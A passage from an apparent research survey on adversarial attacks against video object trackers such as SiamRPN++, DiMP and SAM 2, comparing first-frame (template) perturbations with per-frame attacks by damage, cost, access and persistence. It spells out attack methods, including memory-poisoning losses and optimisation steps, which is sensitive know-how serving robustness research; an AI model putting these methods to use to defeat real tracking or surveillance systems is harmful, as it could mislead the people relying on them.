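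The conclusion is plausible, but trackers that never update also lost more on LaSOT. The table gives the share of precision each tracker lost under the reused perturbation.

| Tracker | Updates | OTB100 | LaSOT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMP | Yes | 1% | 26% | 25 |
| Ocean-online | Yes | 50% | 76% | 25 |
| SiamCAR | No | 59% | 83% | 25 |
| SiamBAN | No | 72% | 82% | 9 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | No | 68% | 73% | 4 |

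SiamCAR has no filters that an update could corrupt, yet its loss grew by as much as DiMP's. Longer videos have more frames after the tracker loses the target, and this alone may explain much of the difference. SiamBAN and SiamRPN++ had already lost about 70% on OTB100, so their losses had less room to grow.

The reused perturbation is also in every search region, so every crop DiMP stores contains it. A template-only attack leaves the later crops clean, so self-poisoning can happen only through crops taken in the wrong place. The experiment therefore can't show how often a template-only attack leads to self-poisoning.

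*Cooling-Shrinking Attack* comes closer to isolating the effect of updating because it tests the same tracker with and without a refresh. On LaSOT, the attack lowered the success score of plain DaSiamRPN from 0.458 to 0.400 (12.7%) and that of DaSiamRPN with UpdateNet from 0.465 to 0.399 (14.2%). The small advantage from updating therefore disappeared under attack. Here too the attacker altered every search region, so UpdateNet was blending perturbed crops into the template. The difference of 1.5 points between the two losses is too small to support a firm conclusion.

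### Transformer trackers with a second template

There is less evidence for MixFormer and its relatives. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the Cooling-Shrinking generators on MixFormerM, perturbing both the template and the search regions. On the VOT2022 short-term benchmark, the attack did not lower the tracker's expected average overlap for boxes, which went from 0.303 to 0.308. For masks, it fell from 0.589 to 0.562. Perturbing the template alone is unlikely to have a larger effect.

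But this is better evidence of how the attack transfers than of how the online template affects it. On TransT-SEG, a version of TransT that also predicts masks, the same generators lowered box overlap only from 0.299 to 0.285, while SPARK, which computes its perturbations from that tracker's gradients, lowered it to 0.012. A perturbation made for MixFormer might do far more damage to it than one made for SiamRPN++.

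The abstract of *Only Once Attack* claims that the attack transfers to discriminative and transformer trackers, but it gives no scores for them and doesn't state whether they refreshed their templates. The claim therefore doesn't show whether the attack works on trackers that do.

No published experiment seems to compute a template-only perturbation on an updating tracker and then run that tracker with refresh on and off. With MixFormer, for example, the attacker could push the first-frame tokens away from their clean values, as in Chen's feature loss, and run the same videos with and without the online template. If the two sets of scores diverged over time, the sign of the gap would show whether dilution or self-poisoning had the larger effect. Scores by frame number would also help, because a whole-video average cannot distinguish a tracker that recovers after 50 frames from one that fails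 in the last 50.

### Attacks aimed at the refresh itself

An attacker could alter the frame that becomes a tracker's new template. To corrupt both templates in a tracker that uses two, the attacker would perturb the first frame and then one more frame at each refresh. The attacker would need to know the update interval, have access to the video stream at those moments, and keep the tracker's confidence above the update threshold. There seems to be no published attack of this kind on single-object trackers, including in 2025 and 2026.

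Some multi-object trackers pass a feature vector for each object from frame to frame, much as ROMTrack passes on its variation tokens. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks these vectors. It fills the tracker's limited slots with confident false tracks, and trains the features of a false track to resemble those of a real track from the previous frame, so that the tracker gives the real object's identity to the false track.

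*See No Evil* (2025) attacks trackers that follow objects matching a written description and keep a buffer of object features from recent frames. If the buffer holds T frames, a single corrupted entry affects the next T − 1 decisions before it drops out, whereas a first frame that the tracker keeps permanently does not expire. Even after the corrupted entry drops out, the tracker may not recover, because mistakes made while the entry was in the buffer can add new wrong entries.

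A template-only attacker might exploit the refresh without altering any later frame, by choosing a first-frame perturbation that makes the tracker store wrong crops. The optimiser would have to simulate the tracker through at least one refresh and reward confident predictions on another object. Gebremedhin and colleagues do part of this for SAM 2 by following the tracker through 20 frames, but they treat the features gathered along the way as constants when they compute gradients. Their optimiser therefore gets no direct signal about how changing the first frame would alter what the tracker stores later. Including that signal would take more memory and computation. The threshold for accepting a crop adds another difficulty, because the gradient of a yes-or-no decision is zero almost everywhere.

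## Memory-based trackers and the prompted frame

Trackers such as TransT-M keep the first crop of the target and one later crop. SAM 2, built to segment any object in images and video (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024), stores features from several whole frames, each combined with a mask of the target. The user marks the target in one frame, normally the first, with clicks, a box or a mask, and the model predicts the target's mask in every later frame. Drawing the tightest box around each mask turns SAM 2 into an ordinary tracker. The user identifies the target only in the prompted frame, so SAM 2 depends on that frame much as a Siamese tracker depends on its template.

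### What the memory bank holds

An image encoder turns each frame into a grid of features. A mask decoder then predicts several candidate masks and estimates how well each one overlaps the target, and the model keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. Because something may hide the target, a separate output predicts whether the target is visible in the frame. If the prediction is negative, the mask is empty.

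To store a frame, a memory encoder shrinks the mask, adds it to the image features and fuses the two with a few convolutional layers:

E_t = G(F(x_t) + D(M_t))

F is the image encoder, D shrinks the mask M_t, and G is the set of layers that fuse the image features with the shrunken mask. The encoder produces the features F(x_t) without using the model's memory. The model also stores an object pointer, a short vector from the decoder that summarises the target in that frame.

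SAM 2's memory bank holds the prompted frame and the six most recent frames, according to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024). Each new frame replaces the oldest of the six, while the prompted frame stays for the whole video. Ravi and colleagues label the recent memories with their position in time but not the prompted frame, because prompted frames are rarer in training and may come from very different distances in time. Unlike the first frame in a running-average template, an altered prompted frame does not fade with updates, so it is as available to the model in frame 1,000 as in frame 10.

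The model reads the bank by attention. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, write the step in simplified form as

A_t = softmax(F_t Bᵀ) B + F_t

where F_t holds the features of the new frame, B the stored memories, and A_t the result from which the decoder predicts the mask. The attention covers every position in every stored frame.

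### How a false first entry spreads

If an attacker adds δ to only the prompted frame, the altered features F(x_0 + δ) corrupt the first memory. If the user marked the target with a click or a box, the decoder also predicts the first mask from these features, so the mask may be wrong too. If the user supplied a mask, SAM 2's public code stores that mask directly, and the attack can only corrupt the features stored with it.

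In frame 1, the memory bank contains only this altered entry. Every frame after the prompted one has clean features, so the error can spread only through the predicted masks. If the mask in frame 1 is right, the model stores clean features with a correct mask and has one good entry to use in frame 2. If the mask is empty although the target is in view, the model stores the target's features as background. The table lists the number of good entries in the two extreme cases.

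| Frame being tracked | Entries in the bank | Good entries if every later mask is right | Good entries if every later mask is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Altering only frame 5 would have much less effect, because that frame's memory leaves the bank after six more frames, while the clean prompted frame stays in the bank and helps the model find the target again. The counts don't measure each entry's share of attention, since the softmax gives more weight to the entries that match best, but they do show why the first few masks matter so much.

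Emptying the first mask is not always enough to cause this. The decoder outputs a number for every pixel, and the model turns these into a mask by applying a threshold. The memory encoder receives the numbers from before the threshold, which Shen and colleagues call soft values. Say the probability of "target" is 0.38 on the target and 0.0003 elsewhere. The thresholded mask is empty, yet the target's outline is still plain in the numbers that enter the memory, and a later frame can recover it. They propose attacking the first memory directly, with the loss

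L_init = ‖Ẽ − E_∅‖² / n + exp(−10 ‖Ẽ − E‖² / n)

Ẽ is the first memory after the attack, E is the clean one, E_∅ is the memory that the clean frame would produce with an all-zero mask, and n is the number of values in a memory. Minimizing the squared distance in the first term moves the attacked memory towards one that shows only background. The exponential equals 1 when the memory has not changed and falls to 0.37 when the mean squared change reaches 0.1, so minimizing it moves the attacked memory away from the clean one.

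The stored prompt can also protect the tracker. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) introduced UAP-SAM2, an attack that uses one perturbation for all videos. The paper attributes the failure of existing attacks on SAM 2 to guidance from the prompt and to the close links between the content of consecutive frames. But the prompt's guidance helps only if the memory of the prompted frame is sound, and a first-frame attack damages that memory.

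### First-frame attacks on older segmentation models

First-frame attacks on video segmentation models predate SAM 2. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Video Object Segmentation via One-shot Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses "one-shot" as Chen and colleagues do, for an attack that perturbs only the first frame. A plain segmentation loss treats all pixels alike, so the background, which usually covers most of the frame, can dominate it, and a large object can outweigh a small one. The paper's white-box attack, which later papers call VOSPGD, counteracts this by giving more weight to objects and their boundaries. For black-box attacks, the paper adds a module that augments the data to imitate earlier frames, so that the perturbation depends less on one model's response to one image.

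The hard-region attack of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation with Hard Region Discovery*, uses the segmentation model's gradients to find regions where the model easily confuses object with background. The resulting hardness map guides the perturbation of the first frame. The attack needs no object categories, so it suits models that segment whatever the user marks.

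Both groups report serious damage to the models of their time, but neither could test SAM 2, which came out a year later. Gebremedhin and colleagues later adapted both attacks and tested them on SAM 2 as baselines for their own attack, DistractAttack. Their version of VOSPGD writes the altered first frame to memory, then presents the clean first frame as if it were the next one and maximises the error on it. Like Chen's optimiser, it simulates tracking on a single image.

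### Searching for regions that compete with the target

Gebremedhin and colleagues first observed SAM 2 on ten clean videos. As the model's confidence fell, its candidate masks differed more from one another, and a larger share of the decoder's attention landed outside the target. Before tracking failed, the model often moved to a distractor, a region that competes with the target. An attacker could therefore use the masks that the model rejects to find regions that might draw it away from the target.

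DistractAttack looks for such regions by running the tracker twice from the same prompt. The clean run gives the target's position in later frames without any annotation, and the attacked run shows which other regions gain influence under the perturbation. The search draws on three kinds of evidence:

- Appearance: regions of the clean frame whose features resemble the target's stored features more than those of its background.
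- Rejected masks: candidate masks from the clean run that cover something other than the selected target.
- Attention: places outside the target where the decoder's attention in the attacked run exceeds what an even spread would give.

The appearance search compares each position u with pairs of stored averages, called prototypes. One prototype, p⁺, averages the features inside the target's mask, and the other, p⁻, averages those outside it. For each pair the score is

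d(u) = max(0, cos(F(u), p⁺) − cos(F(u), p⁻))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for features pointing in the same direction. The attack scales each map by its highest value, averages over the stored pairs, removes the target itself and keeps the strongest remaining regions.

### The two banks

The attacker keeps two banks of prototypes, separate from SAM 2's own memory. The target bank holds up to 20 pairs from the clean run. The pair from the prompted frame always stays. A later pair enters only if the model predicts an overlap above 0.5 and predicts that the target is present, and if the pair's appearance has a cosine similarity below 0.98 to every stored one. These conditions keep out unreliable masks and leave room for views of the target from other sides or in other light.

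The distractor bank holds up to 10 prototypes, taken from the attacked run's features in the regions that the search found. If a new prototype has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with a stored one, the attack blends it into the stored one with a weight of 0.1. Otherwise, the new prototype fills an empty slot or, if the bank is full, replaces the least used entry. A region that repeatedly competes with the target therefore builds up a stable entry. Replacing the oldest entry instead, as SAM 2 does with its recent frames, weakened the prompted-frame attack, raising tracking quality from the full method's 0.076 to 0.211.

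### The three losses

The mask loss penalises the attacked run for predicting "target" inside the region where the clean run finds it. It ignores the background, so the prediction is free to move there. The displacement loss does the opposite in the competing regions:

L_disp = Σ_j w_j · BCE_j(M, 1)

M is the mask in the attacked run, and BCE_j is the binary cross-entropy over region j, which is small when the model assigns the region a high probability of being the target. The weights w_j add up to 1, and each grows with its region's similarity to the distractor bank. Two regions with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 get weights of 88% and 12%, so the loss pushes the prediction mostly toward one region instead of splitting it between several.

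The third loss, which the paper calls clutter corruption, acts on the image features. For a feature vector q from the attacked frame it is

L_con(q) = −ln [S_E / (S_E + S_T)]

where S_E adds up exp(cos(q, e)/0.07) over the distractor bank and S_T does the same over the target prototypes. With one prototype in each bank and similarities of 0.9 to the target and 0.6 to the distractor, the loss is 4.3. If the perturbation makes both similarities 0.75, it drops to 0.69. The attack applies the loss to the average of the frame's features and to individual patches on the target. Chen's feature loss pushes the features away from their clean values in any direction, whereas this one pushes them towards particular rivals.

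In the prompted-frame setting, each optimisation step runs as follows.

1. Add the current δ to the prompted frame and start a clean and an attacked run from the same prompt.
2. Follow both runs for N frames, leaving every frame after the first unaltered, and fill the banks.
3. Add the three losses with equal weights and compute their gradient with respect to δ alone.
4. Move each colour value by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, then clip δ to the bound of 4.

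The attack begins with random noise within the bound and takes 10 such steps. With N = 1 it uses only the prompted frame, while N = 20 also requires the next 19 frames, about two thirds of a second of video at 30 frames per second. An attacker working on a recording already has those frames, but one altering a live stream would have to delay the first frame until they arrive.

### How the experiment measures failure

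The tracking test uses a 100-frame window from each of 104 videos, drawn from four benchmarks. The measures come from the VOTS challenge, a successor to the VOT challenges that doesn't restart the tracker after a failure. Tracking quality, Q, is the overlap between predicted and true boxes, averaged first over the frames of a video and then over videos. A frame scores 1 if the target is absent and the tracker reports it as absent, and 0 if only one of these is true.

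The other measures use only frames in which the target is visible. Robustness is the share of these frames in which the predicted box overlaps the target, and accuracy is the average overlap in the frames where it does. The drift rate is the share in which the tracker gives a box that misses the target completely, and the not-reported rate is the share in which it gives no box. Suppose the target is visible in all four frames of a video. The overlap is 0.6 in one frame and 0.2 in another, the box misses the target in a third, and the tracker gives no box in the last. Then Q is 0.2, accuracy is 0.4, robustness is 0.5, and the drift and not-reported rates are both 25%.

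A segmentation test uses another 100 videos, also cut to 100 frames, in which the user supplies an exact mask for the first frame. Its score, J&F, averages mask overlap and outline accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Results on SAM 2.1-L

The main experiments attacked SAM 2.1-L, the largest model in the improved release of SAM 2. All prompted-frame attacks used a perturbation bound of 4. The whole-video attacks used a bound of 8 and added the same perturbation to every frame of a video.

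| Attack | Altered frames | Q | Drift rate | Not-reported rate | J&F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 87.2 |
| Hard-region attack | Prompted frame | 0.213 | 2.7% | 54.9% | 29.6 |
| VOSPGD | Prompted frame | 0.172 | 2.6% | 69.5% | 24.5 |
| DistractAttack, N = 1 | Prompted frame | 0.131 | 8.7% | 64.3% | 22.0 |
| DistractAttack, N = 10 | Prompted frame | 0.101 | 9.1% | 63.1% | 20.8 |
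| DistractAttack, N = 20 | Prompted frame | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% | 19.6 |
| UAP-SAM2 | All, shared perturbation | 0.689 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 58.7 |
| DistractAttack | All, shared perturbation | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% | 51.0 |

All three prompted-frame methods in the table (the hard-region attack, VOSPGD and DistractAttack) bring SAM 2 close to complete failure over 100 frames, although the first two predate the model. The general vulnerability is therefore not specific to DistractAttack, whose own contribution is smaller. With N = 1, DistractAttack lowers Q by 0.041 and J&F by 2.5 points more than VOSPGD does. On the SA-V segmentation videos, VOSPGD did more damage than DistractAttack did with either N = 1 or N = 10.

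The margin over VOSPGD also depends on using all parts of the method together. All variants in the ablation below alter only the prompted frame and use N = 20.

| Losses | Q | Drift rate | J&F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask loss only | 0.497 | 0.8% | 47.8 |
| Without mask loss | 0.244 | 12.0% | 34.1 |
| Without displacement loss | 0.291 | 3.9% | 37.6 |
| Without clutter loss | 0.202 | 4.1% | 30.9 |
| All three | 0.076 | 9.3% | 19.6 |

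Every reduced version leaves Q above VOSPGD's 0.172, and dropping any one of the three searches leaves it at 0.215 or more. The work is a preprint, and Gebremedhin and colleagues made all the adaptations to SAM 2 themselves. They chose their loss weights by grid search and describe no similar tuning for the baselines, so small differences between the attacks deserve little confidence. But the fall in Q from 0.836 to about 0.2 or less is far too large for tuning to explain.

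### Lost targets and wrong targets

Altering the prompted frame mostly makes SAM 2 predict that the target is absent. Under DistractAttack with N = 20, the tracker gave no box in 66% of the frames with a visible target and put the box elsewhere in 9%. In the remaining 25%, the box touched the target, but with an average overlap of 0.115. A plausible explanation is that the altered memory matches nothing in the clean frames well, so the model predicts that the target is absent, stores an empty mask and has even less to match in the next frame. Siamese trackers such as SiamRPN++ always pick a best candidate, so the same mismatch would put their box in the wrong place.

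With the shared perturbation in every frame, SAM 2's output still overlapped the target in 73% of frames. When it missed the target completely, it marked a wrong place 41% of the time, compared with 12% when only the prompted frame was changed. Gebremedhin and colleagues describe the whole-video attack as the one that sustains misdirection. However, the drift rates are close, at 10.8% for the whole-video attack and 9.3% for the prompted-frame attack, and at a perturbation bound of 16 the prompted-frame attack has the slightly higher rate. The attacks differ more clearly in how often SAM 2 reported no target, which was four times as often under the prompted-frame attack.

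An attack can make a tracker follow the wrong place even when the scene has no strong look-alike, because suppressing the target is enough to make it fail. The test videos from LaSOT and from UTB180, an underwater dataset, come from a selection with many distractors, while those from GOT-10k and an extension of LaSOT show general scenes. With N = 20, Q was 0.010 on LaSOT and 0.156 on UTB180, and the two general sets were in between, at 0.049 and 0.095.

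### Why the shared perturbation did less damage

At the same bound, the gap between the two settings is wider than in the main results.

| Bound ε | Q, prompted frame only | Q, shared perturbation in all frames |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.562 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.420 |
| 16 | 0.046 | 0.390 |

Altering the prompted frame by at most 4 does far more damage than altering all 100 frames by up to 16. Access to more frames doesn't make an attacker weaker, since an attacker who could choose a separate perturbation for each frame could always do at least as well by copying the prompted-frame attack and leaving the other frames unchanged. The whole-video attack must use the same pattern in every frame, including the prompted one, so it doesn't represent the strongest per-frame attack. It was also still improving after 10 steps, as increasing to 15 steps lowered Q from 0.420 to 0.343, while the prompted-frame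 attack improved by only 0.005.

The shared pattern may help the tracker. If the prompted frame and the current frame carry the same distortion, their features shift similarly and may still match. Shen and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained perturbations with a bound of 10 against SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, and used each one unchanged on all test videos. They trained one version on the first frame only, one on the later frames only, and one on both. The table shows J&F on the DAVIS17 videos with mask prompts, where the clean score is 92.2.

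| Perturbation trained on | Added to first frame | Added to later frames | Added to all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

With a perturbation trained on later frames, the tracker scored 13.6 when the first frame was clean and 28.9 when the same pattern was added to the first frame, so altering more frames weakened the attack. The same happened on the two other sets of videos. Training the perturbation on both the first and later frames removed most of this effect, which suggests that an attacker can avoid it, but not simply by using the same perturbation on every frame.

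Attacking the later frames was also more effective here. With joint training, SAM 3's score fell to 23.3 when the perturbation altered only the first frame and to 9.6 when it altered only the later ones, so a clean prompted frame did not protect SAM 3 against a persistent attacker. Gebremedhin and colleagues found the reverse, but DistractAttack optimises a new perturbation for each prompted frame, which favours first-frame attacks, whereas Shen's attack has to use one pattern for every first frame, which puts them at a disadvantage.

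Gebremedhin and colleagues ran seven other attacks in both settings. In segmentation, all seven did more damage through the prompted frame alone, with half the perturbation bound, but only two did in box tracking. A loss that fits SAM 2 poorly can remove the prompted frame's advantage.

### Transfer to SAMURAI, DAM4SAM and other variants

Several trackers keep SAM 2's trained network and change how it chooses or uses memories. SAMURAI selects memories using the target's motion, DAM4SAM manages its memory to reduce confusion from distractors, and SAM2Long follows several possible tracks at once. SAMITE adds prompts about position, and HiM2SAM combines long-term and short-term motion models. These designs might be expected to resist an attack built around distractors.

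SAM 2 variants that select memory frames more carefully only partly resist attacks on the prompted frame. When Gebremedhin and colleagues attacked each variant directly, altering the prompted frame damaged all five more than the shared perturbation did. DAM4SAM was the most robust but still lost most of its tracking quality. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their perturbation to every frame. On DAVIS17 with mask prompts, it left SAMURAI with a J&F of 20.7 and DAM4SAM and SAM2Long with about 16, compared with 12.1 for the plain SAM 2.1-B+, the next size down from SAM 2.1-L. All of these trackers keep the prompted frame as a permanent reference, so selecting recent frames better does not remove the altered frame from memory.

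Perturbations also transferred between variants. Among SAM 2.1, DAM4SAM, SAMURAI, SAMITE and SAM2Long, a prompted-frame perturbation made for one and used on another left Q between 0.076 and 0.192. The shared perturbation left Q between 0.447 and 0.642. Gebremedhin and colleagues present this as a black-box test, but all five trackers use the same SAM 2.1-L weights. The image encoder therefore computes the same wrong features for the altered frame in each tracker, and the attacker lacks only the rules for managing memory. Transfer between the four sizes of SAM 2.1 is a stricter test because their weights were trained separately. Gebremedhin and colleagues report that the attack remains effective in that test, but they didn't test transfer to a memory-based tracker from another family, such as XMem or Cutie.

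How long the damage lasts is less certain than how severe it is. A window of 100 frames is about three seconds of video, or a sixth of the average OTB100 video. Gebremedhin and colleagues evaluated perturbations at frames 400, 700 and 1,000 on ten videos, and Q rose by 28.7% as the windows grew longer, compared with 46.1% for UAP-SAM2. But they optimised those perturbations over frames 0 to 100, while the prompted-frame attack looks ahead at most 20 frames. This suggests they used the whole-video setting, in which the attacker alters every frame. SAM 2's design gives no reason to expect the altered first memory to fade, but the memory bank could start to refill with good entries if the target returns to view after a long gap or the model produces one confident correct mask. A 100-frame test is unlikely to capture either event.

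## Template-only and per-frame attacks compared by cost, access, visibility and persistence

The whole-video attacks on SAM 2 add one shared pattern to every frame. An attacker with access to every frame can also compute a new perturbation for each search region. These per-frame attacks are the natural baseline for template-only attacks. The two kinds differ in how much computation they need, what access they require, how noticeable they are, and how much of the damage remains after the attacker stops.

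### Four per-frame attacks

SPARK starts each frame from the previous frame's perturbation and adds a small correction, with a penalty that keeps most of the correction at zero. It takes two gradient steps per frame, but every 30 frames it discards the accumulated perturbation and takes ten steps from scratch. *SPARK* reports an average of 2.25 steps and 62.1 milliseconds per frame against SiamRPN, whose precision on OTB100 fell from 85.3% to 6.4%. When the attacker steered the box along a random path, the box stayed within 20 pixels of that path in 74.6% of frames. (Another table in the same paper gives 78.9%.)

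*Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack that later papers call RTAA. For each frame, the attack swaps the "target" and "background" labels on the candidate boxes and randomly shifts and rescales the correct box. It then takes gradient steps towards these false labels and the false box, starting from the previous frame's perturbation. With ε = 10, the attack cut DaSiamRPN's success score on OTB100 from 0.655 to 0.050. The score of RT-MDNet, which retrains its classifier during the video, fell from 0.643 to 0.131. The paper does not report the time per frame.

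Both of these attacks need the tracker's gradients. *IoU Attack*, by Jia, Song and colleagues, runs in each frame and assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted boxes.

1. Run the tracker on the clean frame and save the predicted box.
2. Make a heavily noisy copy of the frame, which serves as a direction to move in.
3. Try several random perturbations of equal size and keep the one whose predicted box overlaps least with the saved box and with the box from the previous frame.
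4. Move a little towards the noisy copy, and repeat until the overlap is low enough or the noise reaches its limit.

Each trial requires another run of the tracker, and the attack needed 21.2 runs per frame for SiamRPN++, 31.4 for DiMP and 54.2 for the long-term tracker LTMU. On OTB100, the attack reduced SiamRPN++'s precision from 90.5% to 64.4%, while random noise of the same strength reduced it to 81.8%. DiMP's precision fell only from 86.9% to 79.1% under the attack.

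*Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) trained a generator called FAN (Fast Attack Network) for three hours against SiamFC, with a loss that moves the peak of the score map away from the centre. FAN takes 10 milliseconds per search region and reduced SiamFC's precision on OTB100 from 72% to 18%. To steer the tracker along a chosen path, FAN also alters the template so that the template's features resemble those of the false target.

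### Is a new perturbation for every frame always stronger?

Chen's 2020 template-only attack and the generator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 use the same bound of 16, and the clean trackers score the same in both papers. The 2021 paper also adapts BIM, a method from image classification that takes repeated gradient steps, to attack each search region. The table gives precision on OTB100 in per cent. The SPARK figures come from separate tests with slightly different clean scores, shown in brackets.

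| Attack | Altered input | SiamRPN | SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.6 | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| Chen's 2020 attack | Template | 27.8 | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| BIM | Every search region | 4.6 | 13.7 | 44.8 |
| SPARK | Every search region | 6.4 (85.3) | 32.3 (86.4) | 58.0 (87.8) |
| Chen's 2021 generator | Every search region | 2.9 | 0.3 | 10.5 |

The 2021 generator did the most damage to all three trackers. Against ResNet-50, however, the template-only attack did more damage than BIM or SPARK, although it altered only one frame. This may be because the template optimiser can take up to 100 gradient steps on its one image, while SPARK takes about two per frame, possibly too few for a deep network.

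FAN removed 75% of SiamFC's precision and the template-only attack removed 65%, in separate experiments without a common perturbation bound. So access to every frame helps, but how the perturbation is computed can matter as much as the number of frames.

### Cost over a 1,000-frame video

At 30 frames per second, a 1,000-frame video lasts 33.3 seconds, and the attacker has 33.3 milliseconds per frame. The times in the table are the published times multiplied by the number of frames. The published times were measured on different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

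| Attack | Work for the whole video | Total time | Effect on a 30 frames-per-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template generator | 1 pass | Under 3 ms | Fits within one frame |
| Reused perturbation | 1 pass, then one addition per frame | 8 ms, plus the additions | Fits within one frame |
| Gradient steps on the template | Up to 100 steps | About 1.5 to 21 s (estimate) | Delays the start, then costs nothing |
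| Chen's 2021 generator | 1 pass per frame | 2.25 s | Uses 7% of the time available |
| FAN | 1 pass per frame | 10 s | Uses 30% of the time available |
| SPARK on SiamRPN | 2,250 steps | 62 s | Takes nearly twice the time available |
| BIM on SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | Several steps per frame | 21 minutes | Takes 37 times the time available |
| IoU Attack on SiamRPN++ | 21,200 tracker runs | Depends on the tracker | Needs 636 tracker runs per second |

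The estimate for gradient steps on the template is based on timings from Chen and colleagues. They measured one gradient step on a search region at 14.5 milliseconds for SiamRPN and 212.6 milliseconds for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, so 100 steps would take about 1.5 and 21 seconds. A step on the template should be faster because the template is smaller and the attacker can keep the search region's features in memory. The optimiser may also stop before 100 steps.

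Even a 21-second delay hardly matters for a recorded video. In a live video, about 640 frames go by in that time, so the attacker would have to hold back the first frame or make tracking start late. A template generator avoids this delay. The attacker could also prepare the perturbation in advance, but only if they know what the target will look like.

SPARK misses the deadline even though it was designed to attack real-time trackers. It averages about 16 frames per second, so over a 33-second live video it would fall 29 seconds behind or have to skip about half the frames. At 27.6 milliseconds per step, an ordinary frame takes about 55 milliseconds, but the ten-step frame takes about 276, more than eight frame intervals. After 44 frames, or a second and a half of video, SPARK has already taken the maximum number of gradient steps that the template optimiser takes for the whole video.

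The two faster generators meet the deadline, but the tracker also takes time. SiamFC takes 12 to 17 milliseconds per frame at its published speed, so FAN and SiamFC together would take up to 27 milliseconds on one machine, leaving little extra time for a heavier tracker.

IoU Attack is the slowest to run. When Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran it against ROMTrack, some videos were still unfinished after 48 hours. The attack starts from random noise, and when they restarted it with different initial noise, it moved on to the next video in under two hours. They then limited its final loop to ten steps.

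A per-frame attacker could save time by computing a perturbation for only some frames and reusing it in between. *SPARK* tests this with BIM on SiamRPN. With a new perturbation in every frame, the attack steered the box successfully in 69.6% of frames. With a new one in a random tenth of the frames, success fell to 17.8%. A third version, which nominally renewed the perturbation every ten frames, reached 53.7%. But each renewal takes ten gradient steps, so its reported average of 4.6 steps per frame implies that it renewed the perturbation in nearly half the frames. Perturbations computed for one frame therefore seem to lose their effect quickly in later ones, unlike Nakka and Salzmann's reused perturbation, whose generator trains on many frames at once.

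### What the attacker must be able to reach

A template-only attacker must alter the image that the tracker crops at initialisation, and has to know the box the user drew to align the perturbation with that crop. In a live system, the software makes the crop only after the user has seen the frame and drawn the box. An attacker who alters the camera's video before the user draws the box has to guess which object the user will choose, and waiting for the box means having to alter the frame inside the software that handles it.

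Guessing the target can work to some extent. In one test, *SPARK* gives the attacker the first frame but not the template. The attacker runs an object detector on the frame and assumes that the object nearest the centre is the target. This lowered SiamRPN's precision by 71.0 points, compared with 78.9 when the attacker knew the template, but the success rate for steering the tracker dropped from 74.6% to 50.6%. The guess is probably right more often on OTB100, where each video follows one prominent object, than it would be in a surveillance video of a crowd. A wrong guess would be worse for a template-only attacker, because the perturbation would lie outside the target crop and could not be corrected in a later frame.

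Chen and colleagues (2021) object that a first-frame attack cannot be used on a running tracker, and also claim that it is almost impossible to make a tracker fail by attacking a single video frame. The second claim contradicts the 2020 results by the same first author. It makes sense for a later frame, when a tracker with a fixed template has already stored a clean reference. A template-only attacker who misses the start must wait until the user selects the target again or the tracker refreshes its template.

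A per-frame attacker can start at any time, but must stay in the stream for as long as the attack lasts. Besides the frames, this attacker needs something else, which depends on the method:

- SPARK and RTAA need the weights of the tracker, or of a similar one, for as long as they run.
- IoU Attack needs no weights, but must be able to run the tracker many times on one frame without advancing it to the next. This is easy with a private copy of the tracker and hard with a camera that only streams its results.
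- FAN and Chen's 2021 generator need weights for training but no contact with the tracker afterwards.

SPARK is much weaker when its perturbations are made with weights from a similar tracker instead of the target's own. When *SPARK* tested perturbations made on one version of SiamRPN against versions with different feature networks, precision never fell by more than 16.1 points. FAN transferred better. Liang and colleagues trained it only on SiamFC, and it reduced precision on OTB100 by 51% for SiamRPN and 37% for SiamRPN++.

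Per-frame attackers, like those who reuse a perturbation, need to know where the tracker will make its next crop. SPARK tested an attacker who used the last predicted box from a private copy of the tracker, instead of the attacked tracker's own, and spread the perturbation over the whole frame. Precision still fell by 67.7 points, but successful steering dropped to 46.2%.

### Patterns on physical objects

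An attacker who can't reach the video stream may still be able to put a pattern on an object. Chen and colleagues trained a generator that takes one image of the target and returns a patch no larger than a quarter of the target's box. When they pasted the patch on the targets in OTB100, SiamRPN's precision fell from 87.6% to 25.6%. DiMP's precision fell only from 87.2% to 78.3%, but its success score, which also reflects the size of the box, fell from 67.6% to 44.1%.

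Putting a pattern on the object is a one-time effort for the attacker, but the attack isn't template-only, because the camera captures the pattern in every frame. If the pattern is already on the object when tracking starts, it alters the template and every later search region. If it appears afterwards, it alters only the search regions.

A physical patch may have quite different effects depending on whether it is present at initialisation or appears later. Chen and colleagues filmed objects with the patch and observed that SiamRPN may find the target again once the patch disappears, because its stored target information is unpolluted. This suggests that the patch came into view after initialisation. A patch present from the start would be part of the template and might make the target easier to find, much as adding a later-frame pattern to the first frame made SAM 3 more accurate. To attack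 a tracker through the template, a physical pattern would have to make the target look like something else in the scene, and keep doing so as the angle and light change.

### How visible the changes are

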